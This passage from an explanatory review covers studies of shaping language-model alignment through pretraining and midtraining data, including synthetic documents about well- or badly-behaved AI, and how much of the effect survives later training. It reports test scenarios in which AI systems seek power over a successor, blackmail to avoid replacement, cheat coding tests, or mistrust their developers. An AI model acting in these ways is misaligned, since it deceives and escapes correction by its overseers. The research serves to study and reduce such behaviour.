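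These scores also count against one explanation that Sam and colleagues suggest for the benefit of a delay, that early safety text may interfere with learning the basics of language and so teach the model shallow rules about safety. If that were right, we would expect the model with the earliest start to do worst on general tests, but it did best.

Starting feedback early did not make the models refuse more harmless requests under ordinary sampling. If anything, they complied slightly more often. With Safe Beam Search they refused slightly more, but a larger share of their answers were helpful.

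As in 2023, a later start meant less safety text. Sam and colleagues reply that the amount of safety text can't explain everything, because the models with the most weren't consistently the safest. That's reasonable, but the study apparently has only one pretraining run for each start point and set of ingredients. The spread it reports for ordinary sampling comes from sampling each model's responses five times, which doesn't measure variation between pretraining runs. Chance differences between those runs could also produce an uneven pattern.

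### Adding documents about well-behaved AI

Nobody appears to have tested how much of a conditionally trained model's good behaviour remains after a modern post-training pipeline. The closest evidence for score-based methods comes from two results. Wang and colleagues' masked and unlikelihood models kept their advantage after instruction finetuning, and Li, Tang and colleagues' safety verdicts worked best when the model learned them in both stages.

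There is more evidence about a different kind of intervention. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether models behave badly partly because they were trained on so much text about AI systems that do. They changed the contents of the corpus and trained on it by ordinary imitation, without preference scores.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of better text during *midtraining*, the stage between the main part of pretraining and post-training. They trained one model on the unaltered corpus. For another, they used a list of keywords to remove most discussion of AI, which affected about 9% of the pretraining text. For two more, they added documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved either badly or well in difficult situations. Other language models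 wrote these documents in forms such as news articles, research papers and film plots.

To measure behaviour, the researchers wrote questions that each describe a scenario with two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. "Misalignment" here means the share of questions on which the model picks the bad action, and is unrelated to the 2023 misalignment score. The documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the researchers held out the other 1,503.

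| Corpus | Questions with matching documents | Held-back questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The models evidently did more than copy the rates of good and bad behaviour in the text. Suppose a corpus has 100 passages in which an AI faces such a choice, and it behaves badly in 45 of them. If the models only copied these rates, adding 400 passages of good behaviour would cut the rate of bad behaviour to 45/500, or 9%, and adding 400 passages of bad behaviour would raise it to 445/500, or 89%. In the experiment, a similar quantity of bad examples raised it only to 51%. Tice and colleagues say they lack a clear explanation for much of what happened during training.

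The held-back questions show that the models did not simply memorise the answers. They are still a fairly easy test of generalisation, because they cover the same kinds of risk in the same two-option format. Picking the better of two described actions is also very different from acting well when no options are listed.

### How much is left after post-training

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with supervised finetuning on 2.15 million conversations and direct preference optimisation on 270,000 pairs of responses. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model with the unaltered corpus picked the bad action 34% of the time, and the model with good examples did so 9% of the time. Post-training narrowed the gap between these two models from 36 points to 25.

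The model trained with documents about badly behaved AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on the unaltered corpus. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to correct when a model has seen more of it, just as the 4chan text made toxicity easier to remove.

They also tried adding the good examples at different stages. Adding them only in the last 1% of base-model training used about a tenth as many synthetic tokens as spreading them throughout, and had a larger effect on the base models. After post-training, the model with good examples throughout picked the bad action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model with late examples, so most of the benefit didn't require adding them early.

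Adding the examples late also reduced capability slightly less than adding them throughout training. The average score on seven general benchmarks was 49% with the unaltered corpus, 47% with late examples and 45% with examples throughout. Each condition had one training run, so a difference of two points could be due to chance.

The tasks are different, which may explain why this seems to contradict the 2023 result, in which a late start was clearly worse. A late set of documents can teach a model what AI systems are supposed to do in a few kinds of situation. But toxicity and personal details appear throughout a corpus, and imitating them for billions of tokens affects nearly everything a model writes.

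The post-training in this study was simple by current standards. It included no reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, which developers now use heavily to teach models to reason. Its safety examples mostly concerned misuse and toxicity rather than the deception and power-seeking in the test questions, so it was unlikely to remove differences on those questions.

### The same documents in a reasoning model

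In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, a 2025 reasoning model. Its first author, Korbak, also led the 2023 comparison. The researchers trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about well-behaved AI, one on the same quantity about badly behaved AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised finetuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning questions.

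On the two-option questions, the models ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller than those Tice and colleagues found, and all three models scored much better. The differences were smaller still on the held-out questions. OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, which is slightly stronger than these results suggest, since a clear difference remained on questions close to the documents.

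The difference between models trained on good examples and those trained on bad examples largely disappeared in more realistic tests. The two groups scored about the same on five of seven tests of behaviour in conversation. The models trained on good examples did better on a test of whether a model would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and those trained on bad examples did better on a broad set of moral dilemmas.

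The model behaved at least as well in conversation after training on either kind of document as it did without them. The researchers suggest that training on stories about alignment failures may make the subject more prominent to the model, whether the stories end well or badly. If so, the effect is not a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which stories about bad behaviour would make the model behave worse.

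In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks that it could pass only by cheating, the three versions did not differ significantly on average. Further reinforcement learning affected behaviour more than the choice of documents did.

The OpenAI test may understate the documents' effect in practice. The researchers left out all safety training to isolate the effect of midtraining, so no later training built on what the model had learned from the documents. They also tested only one set of documents, inserted at one stage, and say the effect might last longer if the documents were inserted earlier.

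### When later training pulls the other way

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, reports a more encouraging result. The researchers trained models on synthetic documents discussing a specification of how the model should behave, then finetuned them on examples. Two models with identical finetuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents described. The method also substantially reduced misbehaviour in agents.

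Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found a similar effect and then looked for conditions under which it would fail. They used models of up to 110 billion parameters, far larger than any in the studies of preference scores. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading ships, with one of two motives: to follow a charter of fair rules or to pick the cheapest crew. They trained models on up to a billion tokens of documents about one motive or the other, then finetuned them on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. Finally, they tested the models on cases in which the motives conflicted.

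The results below are for the 110-billion-parameter model with 190 million tokens of documents. In the second row, 164 of the finetuning examples favoured the motive that the documents did not describe.

| Finetuning examples | Charter documents: follows the charter | Profit documents: picks the cheapest crew |
|---|---|---|
| All fit both motives | 90% | 92% |
| 2% favour the other motive | 13% | 46% |

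The effect of midtraining is less fragile than the 2% figure suggests. Only those 164 finetuning examples distinguished between the two motives, and all of them went against the original one. The other 98% fit either motive. But the effect of the documents still weakened when the researchers balanced the evidence by using 10% of examples for each motive.

Real post-training data can easily contain examples that reinforce the wrong behavior, such as a program that passes its tests by cheating. If a few such examples can outweigh a large set of documents, changing the pretraining data doesn't remove the need to get post-training right.

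Asking the models about their values in conversation did not reveal the change. The models with and without the conflicting examples knew the charter about equally well and endorsed it about equally often, even though one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

Baines and colleagues also tested rules that the documents described but the finetuning never demonstrated. Midtraining raised the largest model's rate of following these rules from 19% to 53%, and a 27-billion-parameter model's rate from 26% to 37%. Midtraining helped less when the documents described the rules without showing an AI applying them.

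Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further in another model, which had 26 billion parameters. Charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34 points after supervised finetuning on ambiguous examples, but by 8 points after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still picked the cheapest crew.

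These experiments mostly had one run per setting and used a simple, invented task. Baines and colleagues also cite an Anthropic study in which the effects of similar documents did persist through reinforcement learning. They expect leading developers to have better methods than the published ones.

### Objections from outside the experiments

AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment and that post-training matters much more. Its evidence is that Claude 4 behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, not like a robot from science fiction. The OpenAI results fit this view, but Claude's manner in conversation is weak support for it, because models in the charter experiments that sounded alike in conversation acted very differently when they had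 to make a decision.

A more speculative objection is that the method could make capable models less trustworthy. *Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a forum post, suggests that a model that understands its own situation well might realise that its developers had planted stories to shape its character, and come to deeply mistrust those developers. The damage would be hard to notice because the method would have worked well in weaker models.

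A commenter on *Alignment pretraining could backfire* doubts that this would happen, because the model would have to understand its situation during pretraining or midtraining, or else recall the documents in detail later and reason about them. By then it would probably have trained on many other synthetic documents and have no particular reason to resent these. The backfire objection applies much less directly to labels and loss weights, which involve no invented stories, though a model could in principle work out that its developers had marked some of its training text as bad.
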